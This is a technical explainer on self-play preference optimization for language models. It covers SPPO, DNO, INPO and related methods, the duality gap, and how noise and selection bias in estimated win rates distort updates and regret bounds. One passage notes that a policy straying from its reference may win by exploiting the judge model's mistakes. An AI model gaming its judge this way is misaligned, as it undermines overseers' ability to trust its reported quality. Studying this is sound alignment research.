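# How noise in estimated win rates affects iterative self-play alignment

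## Self-play alignment and the win rates it has to estimate

Self-play alignment is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses. A model trained only to predict text does not yet answer the way people would like, and training on comparisons corrects much of this. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge (a person, or another model in place of people) picks the better one, and training makes responses like the winner more probable. In the standard form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

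Instead of using the score, self-play methods treat training as a game that the model plays against itself. In each round, the model draws several responses to a prompt, the judge compares them with one another, and the update raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the model's current output. The update relies on a response's win rate, which is the average chance that it beats a response drawn from the current model. A model can produce far more responses than the judge can compare, so every round uses an estimate of the win rate based on a handful of them. Over the rounds, the errors in these estimates might cancel out, stall training short of its goal, or drive the model to extremes. The outcome depends on details of the game and the update, which require some vocabulary to state.

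### Preferences that no score can express

Write P(y ≻ y') for the preference probability, the chance that the judge prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. The two directions add up to one, and a response ties with itself, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. A reward model usually turns scores into preference probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is the score:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

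The formula ranks all responses by a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no single rater's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three kinds of rater in equal numbers. With the responses relabelled, the first kind always prefers A to B, the second always prefers B to C, the third always prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. A randomly chosen rater then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, because one third of the raters always choose A and the rest choose at random. The same is true of B over C and C over A.

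Score-based training handles this population badly. If the first kind of rater is slightly rarer than the others, B gets the highest score by a small margin, and a model that maximizes the score answers B every time. If that kind is slightly more common, the model answers A every time. The example only assumes that people disagree with each other, which is not in doubt. It doesn't depend on how often individuals hold cyclic preferences, which is an old and open question in psychology.

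### The preference game

A policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The win rate of a response y against π, written P(y ≻ π), is the average of P(y ≻ y') over responses y' drawn from π. Averaging P(y ≻ π') over responses y drawn from π gives P(π ≻ π'), the chance that a response from π beats one from π'.

Suppose two players each pick a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. One always exists, although it may have to randomize. With equal numbers of the three kinds of rater, the equilibrium puts probability 1/3 on each response. If the first kind's share falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − ε and the other two make up the difference equally, the equilibrium shifts to 1/3 + ε/2 on A, the same on B, and 1/3 − ε on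 C. A small change in the population produces a small change in the model, whereas the score-based solution jumped from always giving one response to always giving another. When a score does explain the preferences, the equilibrium coincides with the policy that is optimal for the score, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

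The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by how badly an opponent could exploit it:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The game is symmetric, so the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. A policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three, so its gap is 2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium and never exceeds 1.

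### One round of multiplicative weights

Most self-play methods are approximations to a single update rule, multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

In round t, the update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size η sets how much a win rate changes a response's log-probability.

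Take the 2/3 cycle again, suppose the current policy answers A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and set η = 1. The win rate of A is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.517. The full round looks like this:

| Response | Probability before | Win rate | exp(η × win rate) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.517 | 1.676 | 0.508 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.450 | 1.568 | 0.285 |
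| C | 0.200 | 0.533 | 1.705 | 0.207 |

C grows fastest in relative terms because the model mostly answers A and C beats A. Once C is common, B will start to gain because B beats C, and then A will gain. The calculation contains no noise, but the policy still cycles, and this update moves it further from the equilibrium, raising the duality gap from 0.067 to 0.074.

### What the exact update guarantees

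Something does converge, though, and the argument is short. Regret is the payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned over T rounds, minus what the learner actually earned. No-regret learning means that this difference, divided by T, shrinks to zero. In self-play the learner always faces a copy of itself and so earns exactly 1/2 per round, which makes the regret

Regret = max over π of Σ P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2

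The average policy picks one of the T rounds at random and answers with that round's model. The win rate of a policy π against it is therefore the mean of P(π ≻ π_t) over the rounds. It follows that regret per round is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half, and the duality gap is twice that. Swamy and colleagues prove this for any no-regret learner. They also show that one learner is enough for a two-player game, because two copies that start alike and face mirror-image payoffs always make identical updates.

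It remains to bound the regret. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, proved that a player using this kind of update suffers an average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply the result to the preference game. With the constants worked through, their argument gives

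gap(average policy) ≤ η/2 + 2D/(ηT)

Here D is the largest KL divergence from any competing policy to the starting policy. (The KL divergence of π from π' is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π'(y)); it is zero when the two agree.) The first term grows with the step size η, while the second shrinks. They are equal at η = 2√(D/T), where the bound becomes 2√(D/T). So with a step size of order 1/√T, the average policy's duality gap is of order 1/√T.

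For three responses and a uniform start, D is log 3, about 1.1. The bound on the gap is then 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.021 after 10,000. The bound is much weaker for language models, because D grows with the improbability of whole responses. If some competing response starts with probability e^−100, which is not unusual for a paragraph, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 40,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three. The theorem is good reason to think that the update has the right target, but it is no evidence that three rounds are enough to reach it.

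The average policy's gap can shrink faster in easier games. Swamy and colleagues show that it falls roughly as 1/T when one policy beats every other by a clear margin and the rest beat one another by no more than that margin.

### Average policy, last policy and the pull towards a reference

All of this concerns the average policy, which developers rarely deploy. Doing so would mean storing the model from every round and choosing one at random for each prompt. Developers instead deploy the last policy, the model from the final round. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) stress in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that under the plain update, the average policy converges to the equilibrium while the individual policies cycle around it.

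The usual remedy is KL regularization. Each player pays a penalty, of strength β, for straying from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The game's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

and the multiplicative-weights update acquires a pull back towards the reference:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

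Developers had a reason for the penalty before anyone worried about cycling. A judge that is itself a trained model tends to be accurate on text like the reference policy's and unreliable on text that differs greatly from it, so a policy that moves far from the reference may win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make this case against unregularized self-play in *RSPO* and add a penalty term to the self-play loss.

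The theoretical benefit of regularization is that the game has exactly one equilibrium and the last policy can converge to it. Munos and colleagues prove, for their own variant of the update with exact win rates and shrinking steps, that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the last policy is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). At β = 0.1 this bound is 800/(T+1), so a weaker pull requires more iterations to guarantee the same closeness. A stronger pull, however, can move the regularized game's equilibrium further from what the judge's preferences alone would select.

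### SPPO step by step

Wu and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) is a convenient reference case because its training target directly includes an estimated win rate. One round goes as follows.

1. For each prompt, the current policy π_t generates K responses.
2. The judge, a small model trained to compare pairs of responses, supplies a preference probability for every pair among the K.
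3. Each response's estimated win rate is the average of its K preference probabilities, including the 1/2 for its comparison with itself.
4. The procedure keeps only the responses that the judge scores highest and lowest on average, and discards the others. (The algorithm could train on all K; Wu and colleagues kept two to match earlier recipes that train on pairs.)
5. Training adjusts the model to minimize, over the kept responses, the squared error

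   ( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η (estimated win rate of y − 1/2) )²

6. The result becomes π_{t+1}, and the next round starts with fresh prompts and fresh responses.

The fifth step is the multiplicative weights update in logarithmic form. Taking logs of the exact update gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z, where Z normalizes the probabilities to sum to one. Z involves every possible response, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2. A response's probability then rises if it beats the current policy more than half the time and stays the same if it wins exactly half the time.

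The accuracy of the replacement depends on the preferences and on η. If a fair coin toss decided each comparison in advance, log Z would tend to η/2 as K grows. If the responses had a strict ranking, it would tend to log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 0.54 at η = 1 but close to η when η is large. In the worked round above, log Z is 0.5006, so the replacement introduces almost no error.

The same round shows how sampling affects the training targets. Suppose K = 5 and the current policy produces A three times, B once and C once, which is an ordinary draw. The estimated win rates are then 0.500 for A, 0.433 for B and 0.567 for C. SPPO keeps C and B, and trains the log-probability of C to rise by 0.067η and that of B to fall by the same amount. With exact win rates, the target for C would be a rise of 0.033η, half as large, and the target for B would be a fall of 0.050η. A would also have a small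 target rise, but here it gets no training signal.

The convergence theorem of Wu and colleagues does not cover estimated win rates. It assumes that each round carries out the exact update, with true win rates, the true normalizer and a model flexible enough to fit the target perfectly. For the sampled version, they note only that it recovers the exact update as K goes to infinity, which leaves open what happens at practical values of K. The algorithm also trains on two selected responses, whereas the theorem averages over all of them, and it returns the last policy, whereas the theorem bounds the average. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which re-implements the related method DNO, states that DNO's practical procedure, with its finite samples and model-generated ratings, "does not inherit these guarantees."

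### The neighbouring methods

Other self-play methods differ mainly in where the win rate enters and in which policy their theory covers.

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, draws opponents from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, and the 1/(T+1) bound above is the guarantee for its last policy. SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, uses the win rate as the reward for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In their simulated control tasks, the opponents are the policy's own recent attempts, kept in a queue of typically 10 to 100.

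*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DNO, which fits the difference between two responses' log-probability changes to the difference between their win rates, so that the normalizer cancels. The practical version of DNO drops the win-rate target and repeatedly trains the model to favour the better response in pairs with clearly different ratings.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, which avoids estimating a response's win rate altogether. It trains on single judged pairs, using a loss that the regularized update minimizes given unlimited data. With limited data, randomness still enters through the sampled pairs and the judge's verdicts.

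MPO, from Wang and colleagues, regularizes towards a reference policy and periodically replaces that reference with the latest policy, so that the last policy can approach the equilibrium of the original game. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) presents a variant of INPO's scheme that improves the duality-gap bound from order 1/√T to order 1/T.

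These rates describe how fast each method would find the equilibrium if it knew the game's payoffs. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing analyses treat the preference game as fixed and known, while in training the payoffs can be learned only from costly comparisons of responses that the current policy happens to produce.

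## What a handful of comparisons says about a win rate

For a given prompt, a response y has a true win rate w against the current policy, and the estimate ŵ is y's average result against K sampled opponents. ŵ can differ from w because the K opponents happen to be weaker or stronger than the policy's usual output. It can also differ because verdicts are random. A person who would prefer y six times in ten still gives only a yes or no when asked once. Both errors are sampling noise, so they average out over fresh draws.

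Unlike sampling noise, judge error does not average out as K grows. If a judge model gives y too high a probability against most opponents, ŵ settles on the wrong number. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found this kind of error in SPPO's judge, which often gives a high win probability to one of two responses that mean nearly the same thing. The calculations below assume the judge's probabilities are correct, and show how large the sampling noise is and how the training recipes handle it.

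### How far off an estimate can be

Suppose the judge casts m independent votes on each pair. Fix an opponent y' and write P for P(y ≻ y'). The average of the m votes has mean P and variance P(1 − P)/m. P itself changes from one opponent to the next, which adds a variance of its own. Averaging over K independent opponents divides the sum by K:

Var(ŵ) = [ Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/m ] / K

The variance and the expectation inside the brackets are over opponents drawn from the policy. If a judge model outputs a probability instead of a vote, m is effectively infinite and only Var(P)/K remains. With a single vote per pair (m = 1), Var(P) is E[P²] − w² and E[P(1 − P)] is w − E[P²], so the brackets sum to w(1 − w), however the preference probabilities are spread around their mean. This sum is at most 1/4 and extra votes can only reduce it, so the variance of the estimate is at most 1/(4K). At K = 5,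 the standard deviation can reach 0.22, on a scale where 0.5 means "no better than the current policy".

If the total number of votes, Km, is fixed, the second term in the formula is constant and the first falls as K grows. Five opponents with one vote each therefore never give a noisier estimate than one opponent with five votes, and usually give a less noisy one.

In the worked round of the previous section, A and C had win rates of 0.517 and 0.533. For A, Var(P) is 0.014 and E[P(1 − P)] is 0.236. With five opponents and a judge that reports exact probabilities, the estimate of A's win rate has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the judge instead gives one vote per opponent, the standard deviation is 0.22. Both exceed the gap of 0.017 between A and C, so either estimate will often rank them wrongly.

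Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives sample sizes that are safe for any preferences:

Pr(|ŵ − w| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which takes 185 opponents for an error within 0.1 and 738 for an error within 0.05. The bound is conservative: a normal approximation with the worst-case variance gives about 96 and 384, and far fewer may be enough if the judge reports probabilities. But five opponents are too few for a precise estimate in general under any of these calculations. At K = 5, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees an error below 0.61 with 95% confidence.

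Theorems about noisy self-play usually assume idealized noise. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, assume that the errors have mean zero given the current policy, that errors for different responses are independent, and that each error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance σ². A win rate averaged over K independent opponents meets the first and third assumptions, with σ² = 1/(4K). The second fails when, as in SPPO, the K sampled responses serve as one another's opponents, because one weak response raises the estimated win rates of several others.

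If a score explains the preferences, part of these shared errors cancels, because a weak opponent raises most estimates together and the update rescales the probabilities. In a cycle, the errors may not cancel. An opponent B raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for C, so sharing opponents can make the difference between them noisier. In the worked round, with exact preference probabilities, the estimated difference between C and A has a standard deviation of 0.10 if both face the same five opponents and 0.08 if each faces its own five.

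The assumption that the noise has mean zero is the easier one to violate. Common shortcuts in the recipes introduce a bias that more data does not remove.

### Counting a response against itself

Because SPPO's average includes y's tie with itself, only K − 1 of the K comparisons carry information. Given y, the expected estimate is

E[ŵ] = (1/K) · 1/2 + ((K − 1)/K) · w

Suppose we estimate a response's win rate by averaging its comparisons with K sampled responses, including itself, and count the self-comparison as 1/2. This biases the estimate toward 1/2. Its expected margin over 1/2 is the true margin multiplied by (K − 1)/K, which is 0.8 at K = 5 and 0.5 at K = 2. Dropping the self-comparison and dividing by K − 1 removes the bias.

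On average, the shrinkage never turns a winner into a loser. Since SPPO's training target is η times the estimated margin, the shrinkage acts exactly like a smaller step size, which for K = 5 is 0.8η instead of η. This matters mainly in experiments that vary K. An experimenter who compares K = 2 with K = 5 at the same η is also comparing effective step sizes of 0.5η and 0.8η, and could mistake the effect of the smaller step for an effect of the noise.

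The constant tie also makes the estimate look steadier than it is. With single votes at K = 5, it lowers the largest possible standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.20, but it shrinks the signal by a larger proportion. Only four opponents contribute to the estimate, so it is as noisy relative to the signal as an ordinary estimate from four opponents.

### Keeping the best and the worst

SPPO keeps only the best-rated and worst-rated of the K responses. In a small group, the best-rated response ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it happened to be compared with weak responses, so its estimated win rate tends to be too high.

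The size of the effect depends on how orderly the preferences are. Wu and colleagues consider two extremes when choosing their normalizing constant. In the first, all possible responses have a strict ordering, and the better one always wins. The response ranked i-th from the bottom among K beats i − 1 others and ties with itself, so its estimated win rate is (i − 1/2)/K. With K = 5, the best response always scores 0.9 and the worst 0.1.

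Under such an ordering, the true win rate of a randomly drawn response is its quantile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of K uniform draws averages K/(K + 1), so the best of five has an expected true win rate of 5/6, or 0.83. Its estimated margin over one half is 0.40 and its expected true margin is 0.33, so the estimate inflates the margin by a factor of 1.2. Without the self-comparison, the best response would score 1.0 and the factor would be 1.5. The self-comparison multiplies the estimated margin by 0.8, which lowers the inflation from 1.5 to 1.2, offsetting part of the bias from selection.

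| K | Estimated win rate of the best | Expected true win rate | Margin inflated by | Inflation without the self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.952 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The best of five responses scores 0.9 on every prompt, whether it is excellent or only the least bad of a poor sample. In nine draws out of ten, its true win rate is between 0.55 and 0.99. The estimate therefore shows only which response won, and SPPO's target is always +0.4η for the winner and −0.4η for the loser.

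Even with unlimited data, those fixed targets distort the update, because they are too high for moderately good responses and slightly too low for the very best. A response with a true win rate of 0.7 is the best of five with probability 0.7⁴, about 0.24, and the worst with probability 0.3⁴, about 0.008. When SPPO keeps it, its target averages 0.37η, nearly twice the correct 0.2η. A response with a win rate of 0.99 gets 0.40η instead of 0.49η.

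Now suppose that all responses are equally good and that the judge casts one random vote per pair. Ten coin tosses then decide the ten comparisons among five responses. Over the 1,024 possible outcomes, the top response wins 3.29 of its four comparisons on average, which gives it an estimated win rate of 0.76. Its true win rate is 0.50, so the whole margin is an artefact. This is a milder problem than the distortion under a strict ordering, because a response that kept reappearing with fresh opponents would come last as often as first, and its targets would cancel. The targets do harm only if the response does not reappear.

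Selection also complicates an experiment in which Wu and colleagues varied K. They still sampled five responses and kept the best and worst, but for K = 2 they estimated the win rates from those two alone. The winner's estimate is then (1/2 + P(winner ≻ loser))/2, which is 0.75 under a strict ordering. Its margin over 1/2 is 0.25, which is below the expected true margin of 0.33, whereas the K = 5 margin of 0.40 is above it. In this extreme case, reducing K from 5 to 2 cuts the step size by three eighths and adds no noise.

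A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the two responses with one set of comparisons and estimating their win rates against a fresh set of opponents. This requires more calls to the judge.

### Exponentiating a noisy estimate

Even an unbiased estimate of the win rate can give a biased update, because multiplicative weights takes its exponential. Write ŵ = w + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance s². The average weight is

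E[exp(ηŵ)] = exp(ηw) · E[exp(ηe)] ≈ exp(ηw) · exp(η²s²/2)

The approximation is exact for normally distributed errors and good for other distributions when ηs is small. An error of +0.1 raises the weight by more than an error of −0.1 lowers it, so noise raises the average weight. This increase comes from a minority of draws with large positive errors, while the typical weight doesn't rise.

The factor differs between responses because s² does. If s² were the same for every response, the factor would cancel when the update rescales the probabilities. With single votes, s² is proportional to w(1 − w), so responses with win rates near one half gain probability relative to clear winners and clear losers. With a judge that reports probabilities, s² is proportional to Var(P), so the gain goes to polarizing responses, which beat some opponents decisively and lose decisively to others.

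Suppose that half of the policy's probability is spread over thousands of steady responses that tie with everything. The other half is spread over thousands of polarizing ones. These tie with the steady responses, but between any two of them one always wins, as if a coin toss had decided it in advance. Every response has a win rate of one half, and the exact update would leave the policy alone. Now score each response against itself and four opponents of its own, so that K = 5. Wu and colleagues work out the average weight for coin-toss preferences in the course of justifying their constant. With a slip of a factor of two corrected, each coin-toss comparison multiplies the average weight by cosh(η/(2K)), the mean of exp(η/(2K)) and exp(−η/(2K)). Ties change nothing. Half of a polarizing response's opponents are polarizing too, so four opponents raise its average weight by

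[ (1 + cosh(η/10)) / 2 ]⁴

At η = 1 the factor is 1.01, and polarizing responses grow from 50% to 50.25% of the policy in one round. At η = 10 the factor is 2.6 and their share rises to 72%, although the preferences don't favour them.

The approximation exp(η²s²/2) gives 1.01 and 2.7 for the same two cases. It fails completely at η = 1,000, the value that Wu and colleagues used, because ŵ cannot exceed 1 and real errors don't have the tail of a normal distribution. About one polarizing response in 256 meets four polarizing opponents and beats them all. At this step size, those few responses would take practically all the probability if training carried out the update in full.

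The example depends on the policy having many possible responses. If it had only one steady and one polarizing response, each at 50%, a lucky draw would raise the polarizing response's probability by exactly as much as an unlucky draw would lower it, and the average would stay at 50%. The bias carries over fully to the probabilities only when each response has a small share of the total, as is normal for a language model.

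### What a squared-error fit does with the noise

SPPO trains the language model to fit a squared-error target, η(ŵ − 1/2), which is linear in ŵ, instead of applying the multiplicative formula directly. Whether the exponentiation bias appears therefore depends on whether training averages the noise before the model converts log-probabilities into probabilities.

Let f(y) be the change that the model learns for response y, and let t be the noisy target. For any fixed f, the expected loss splits into two parts:

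E[(f(y) − t)²] = E[(f(y) − E[t | y])²] + E[Var(t | y)]

The cross term vanishes because t's deviation from its conditional mean averages zero. The second part doesn't depend on f, so noise raises the loss without moving its minimum. With enough data, the best fit is the average target for each response, which is correct if the estimates are unbiased. The noise averages out before exponentiation, so polarizing responses gain no advantage. However, the fit preserves any bias in the targets, including the shrinkage from self-comparison and the distortion from selection.

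With one target per response, a sufficiently flexible model reaches zero loss by setting f(y) = t everywhere, which means it memorizes the error in every target. Its probabilities then contain the exponential of the noise, so the full bias described in the previous section returns.

Language-model training data is of this second sort, because a paragraph-long response almost never occurs twice. Each round of SPPO uses about 20,000 prompts and keeps two responses for each, giving about 40,000 targets. But a neural network cannot set each response's probability separately. An update that makes one polite refusal more likely also makes similar refusals more likely. If n responses with equal win rates and independent errors share an adjustment, its noise variance is s²/n instead of s². Stopping early also limits memorization, and Wu and colleagues carry forward the model from the first pass over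 each round's prompts. How much noise remains depends on how the network generalizes, which cannot be determined by calculation alone.

### Learning from single comparisons

If the fit already does the averaging, estimating a win rate for each response beforehand is unnecessary. INPO skips this estimate and needs only one verdict per pair.

Define, for the regularized game,

f(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y)

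The exact regularized update makes f(y) equal to ηw(y) plus a constant, where w(y) is the win rate of y against π_t. For two responses the constant cancels, so the goal is f(y) − f(y') = η(w(y) − w(y')). INPO draws y and y' independently from the current policy and asks for one verdict. Let v be +1/2 if y wins and −1/2 if y' wins. The loss is

( f(y) − f(y') − ηv )²

Zhang and colleagues prove that its expectation differs from that of the loss with the true difference in win rates only by a constant. The terms that involve f alone are the same in both losses, and the terms without f don't affect training. It remains to check that the cross terms agree:

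E[(f(y) − f(y')) v] = E[(f(y) − f(y')) (w(y) − w(y'))]

On the left side, the average of v over opponents and verdicts is w(y) − 1/2 given y, and 1/2 − w(y') given y'. Because y and y' come from the same distribution, the left side equals 2E[f(y)(w(y) − 1/2)]. When the right side is expanded, the products f(y)w(y) and f(y')w(y') contribute 2E[f(y)w(y)]. The two mixed products together subtract E[f(y)], because the policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2. The right side therefore also equals 2E[f(y)(w(y) − 1/2)], so the two losses have the same expected gradient and the same minimum. *COMAL* (2024) uses this result, taking the INPO loss as a building block because its minimizer is the exact regularized step.

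The identity is not obvious, because the target for a particular pair is usually wrong. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and the policy is uniform over the three, then every win rate is one half and f should be constant. But the verdicts set a target of η/2 for each of the differences f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A). No function can meet all three targets, and the least-squares fit is constant. The errors cancel because each response is compared with many opponents. If no response appears in more than one pair, a flexible model can meet every target, and it memorizes the verdicts just as it would memorize noisy win rates.

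Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. It is the same loss with ηβ = 1, which removes the term in π_t. Training draws new pairs from the policy as it changes, without waiting for a round to finish. The paper shows that the expected gradient then points in the same direction as gradient ascent on the regularized payoff against a copy of the current policy.

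Calandriello and colleagues also compare the variance of this gradient with that of a simpler estimate, which adjusts only y and uses y' as an opponent. The pairwise estimate is the average of the simpler one and its mirror image with y and y' swapped. Averaging two quantities with the same distribution can never raise the variance, and the condition they give for lowering it implies that it falls by at least half.

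Zhou and colleagues use a third response to obtain an unbiased gradient in another way. They draw an opponent y'' from the policy and replace the two win rates with single verdicts on y against y'' and y' against y'', so each pair requires two verdicts. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the target, so any target with the right mean for each pair leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The responses y and y' need not come from the current policy. The gradient formula in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the distribution of the pairs shapes the direction of the step, while the distribution of the opponents determines which equilibrium training is meant to reach.

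The arithmetic supports a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that avoiding win-rate estimates may prevent the damage from estimation errors. Comparing five responses with one another takes ten verdicts and yields five targets, each based on four informative comparisons. Ten separate pairs also take ten verdicts, but they cover twenty responses with one comparison each. This gives four times as many targets, each with roughly four times the variance. The two schemes leave about the same amount of noise in the network if it averages over similar responses, but single comparisons leave more if it memorizes.

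The published INPO experiments also depart from the identity, which requires both responses to be plain draws from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues generate eight responses per prompt, use an eleven-comparison tournament to find the best and worst, and train on that pair. Under a strict ordering, the win rates of the best and worst of eight differ by 7/9 on average, but the loss still sets the target gap at η/2. With K responses per prompt, the update that best fits such pairs, among those proportional to the true win rates, has a step size of (K + 2)/(2K) times η, or 0.625η at K = 8. Selection inflates the average push in SPPO, but it weakens the update in INPO because the target stays fixed while the difference in win rates grows.

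## Theorems on the average policy: why unbiased noise does little harm

Win-rate estimates from a single round can be far off, but their errors largely cancel when the policy is averaged over many rounds of self-play. The 1/√T guarantee for exact win rates therefore also holds for unbiased estimates, and sampling noise at most triples the bound.

### The proof with noisy estimates

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and training starts from the uniform policy. In each round t, training draws K fresh opponents from the current policy π_t, and the judge compares every response with each of them. Let w_t(y) be the true win rate of y against π_t, and let ŵ_t(y) be the average of y's K results. The proof requires ŵ_t(y) to lie between 0 and 1 and to be conditionally unbiased, meaning that its expected value, given everything before round t, is w_t(y). The errors for different responses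 may be correlated, so all responses can face the same opponents.

Begin by treating the estimates as if they were the true payoffs. Let Z_t be the number that normalizes the update in round t. After T rounds, response y has probability (1/N) exp(η Σ ŵ_t(y)) / (Z_1 ⋯ Z_T). This cannot exceed 1, so

η Σ ŵ_t(y) − log N ≤ Σ log Z_t

Write ŵ_t(π_t) for the average estimate over responses drawn from π_t. Z_t is the average of exp(ηŵ_t(y)) over the same responses. Hoeffding's lemma limits such an average for any quantity between 0 and 1, and here it gives log Z_t ≤ η ŵ_t(π_t) + η²/8. Substituting this and dividing by η,

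Σ ŵ_t(y) − Σ ŵ_t(π_t) ≤ log N/η + ηT/8

This holds for any estimates between 0 and 1, however noisy or wrong. The bias from exponentiating noisy estimates needs no separate treatment, because the inequality applies directly to the noisy weights.

The left side is the regret on the estimated payoffs, and the true regret differs from it by the accumulated errors. Each opponent contributes an error with mean zero and a range of at most 2/K. The policy depends on earlier errors, but the errors in round t still have mean zero because training draws that round's opponents only after fixing π_t. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, a sum whose next step has mean zero whatever came before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that a total of TK such errors is of order √(T/K). Each of the N responses has its own total, and the largest is at most √(2T log N/K) on average.

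The duality gap is twice the regret per round. With η = √(8 log N/T), this gives

expected gap(average policy) ≤ √(2 log N/T) + 2√(2 log N/(TK)) = (1 + 2/√K) · √(2 log N/T)

The first term is the bound for exact win rates, and the second is the amount that sampling adds to it. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, log N in the second term becomes log(N/δ).

### Trading rounds for opponents

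The sampling term depends only on the product TK, the total number of opponents. One opponent per round is therefore enough if there are enough rounds. At K = 1 the bound is three times the exact one, so nine times as many rounds make up for the noise. For 1,000 responses and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives these requirements:

| Opponents per round (K) | Rounds (T) | Opponents in total (TK) |
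|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| 4 | 5,500 | 22,100 |
| 16 | 3,100 | 49,700 |
| 64 | 2,200 | 138,000 |
| Exact win rates | 1,400 | n/a |

A single opponent per round makes the best use of each comparison, because the policy can update before the next one. Larger values of K make sense when each round takes a lot of computation, as it does for language models, which must generate new responses and train again every round. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 1 opponent to 16 saves three quarters of the rounds, and going from 16 to 64 saves less than a third of the remainder.

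The step size η does not appear in the sampling term, so a noisier estimate doesn't require a smaller step. This holds only for the average policy, since individual policies behave very differently under noise.

The bound is uninformative for SPPO for any K, because its general form contains the term η/4. At the step size Wu and colleagues used (η = 1,000), this term is 250, but the gap never exceeds 1.

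### When training sees only sampled responses

The proof assumes an estimate for every response, which takes NK verdicts per round. With 1,000 responses and one opponent per round, the run in the table needs over 12 million verdicts, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses to a prompt. Training provides information only about the sampled responses. This is bandit feedback, in which a learner observes only the payoff of the choice it made.

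The learner can still get unbiased estimates from one verdict per round. It draws a response y and an opponent from π_t and asks which one wins. If y loses, its estimated loss is 1/π_t(y). All other responses get an estimate of zero, as does y if it wins. A response with probability 1/1,000 therefore gets an estimated loss of 1,000 when it is drawn and loses. This makes up for the rounds in which it isn't drawn, but the estimates no longer lie between 0 and 1.

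The regret bound for such estimates replaces ηT/8 with

(η/2) Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y) · (estimated loss of y in round t)²

In expectation, each response contributes π_t(y) × π_t(y) × (1 − w_t(y))/π_t(y)², which is at most 1, so the inner sum is at most N. With standard refinements that control the rare huge estimates, the duality gap is of order √(N log N/T) instead of √(log N/T), so reaching a given gap takes about N times as many rounds. But with bandit feedback each round needs only one verdict from the judge instead of N, so the total number of verdicts stays about the same.

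Neither version is practical when N is the number of possible paragraphs. Self-play on language models can work only because a network generalizes from the sampled responses to similar ones. The regret proof does not model this generalization.

### DNO's bound for a model that generalizes

Rosset and colleagues prove a theorem for DNO that does include generalization. It concerns one round, in which training fits the model to n pairs of responses, and it bounds the distance between the resulting policy and the exact multiplicative-weights update. With probability 1 − δ,

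average squared total variation distance ≤ constant × C R² log(|Π|/δ) / n

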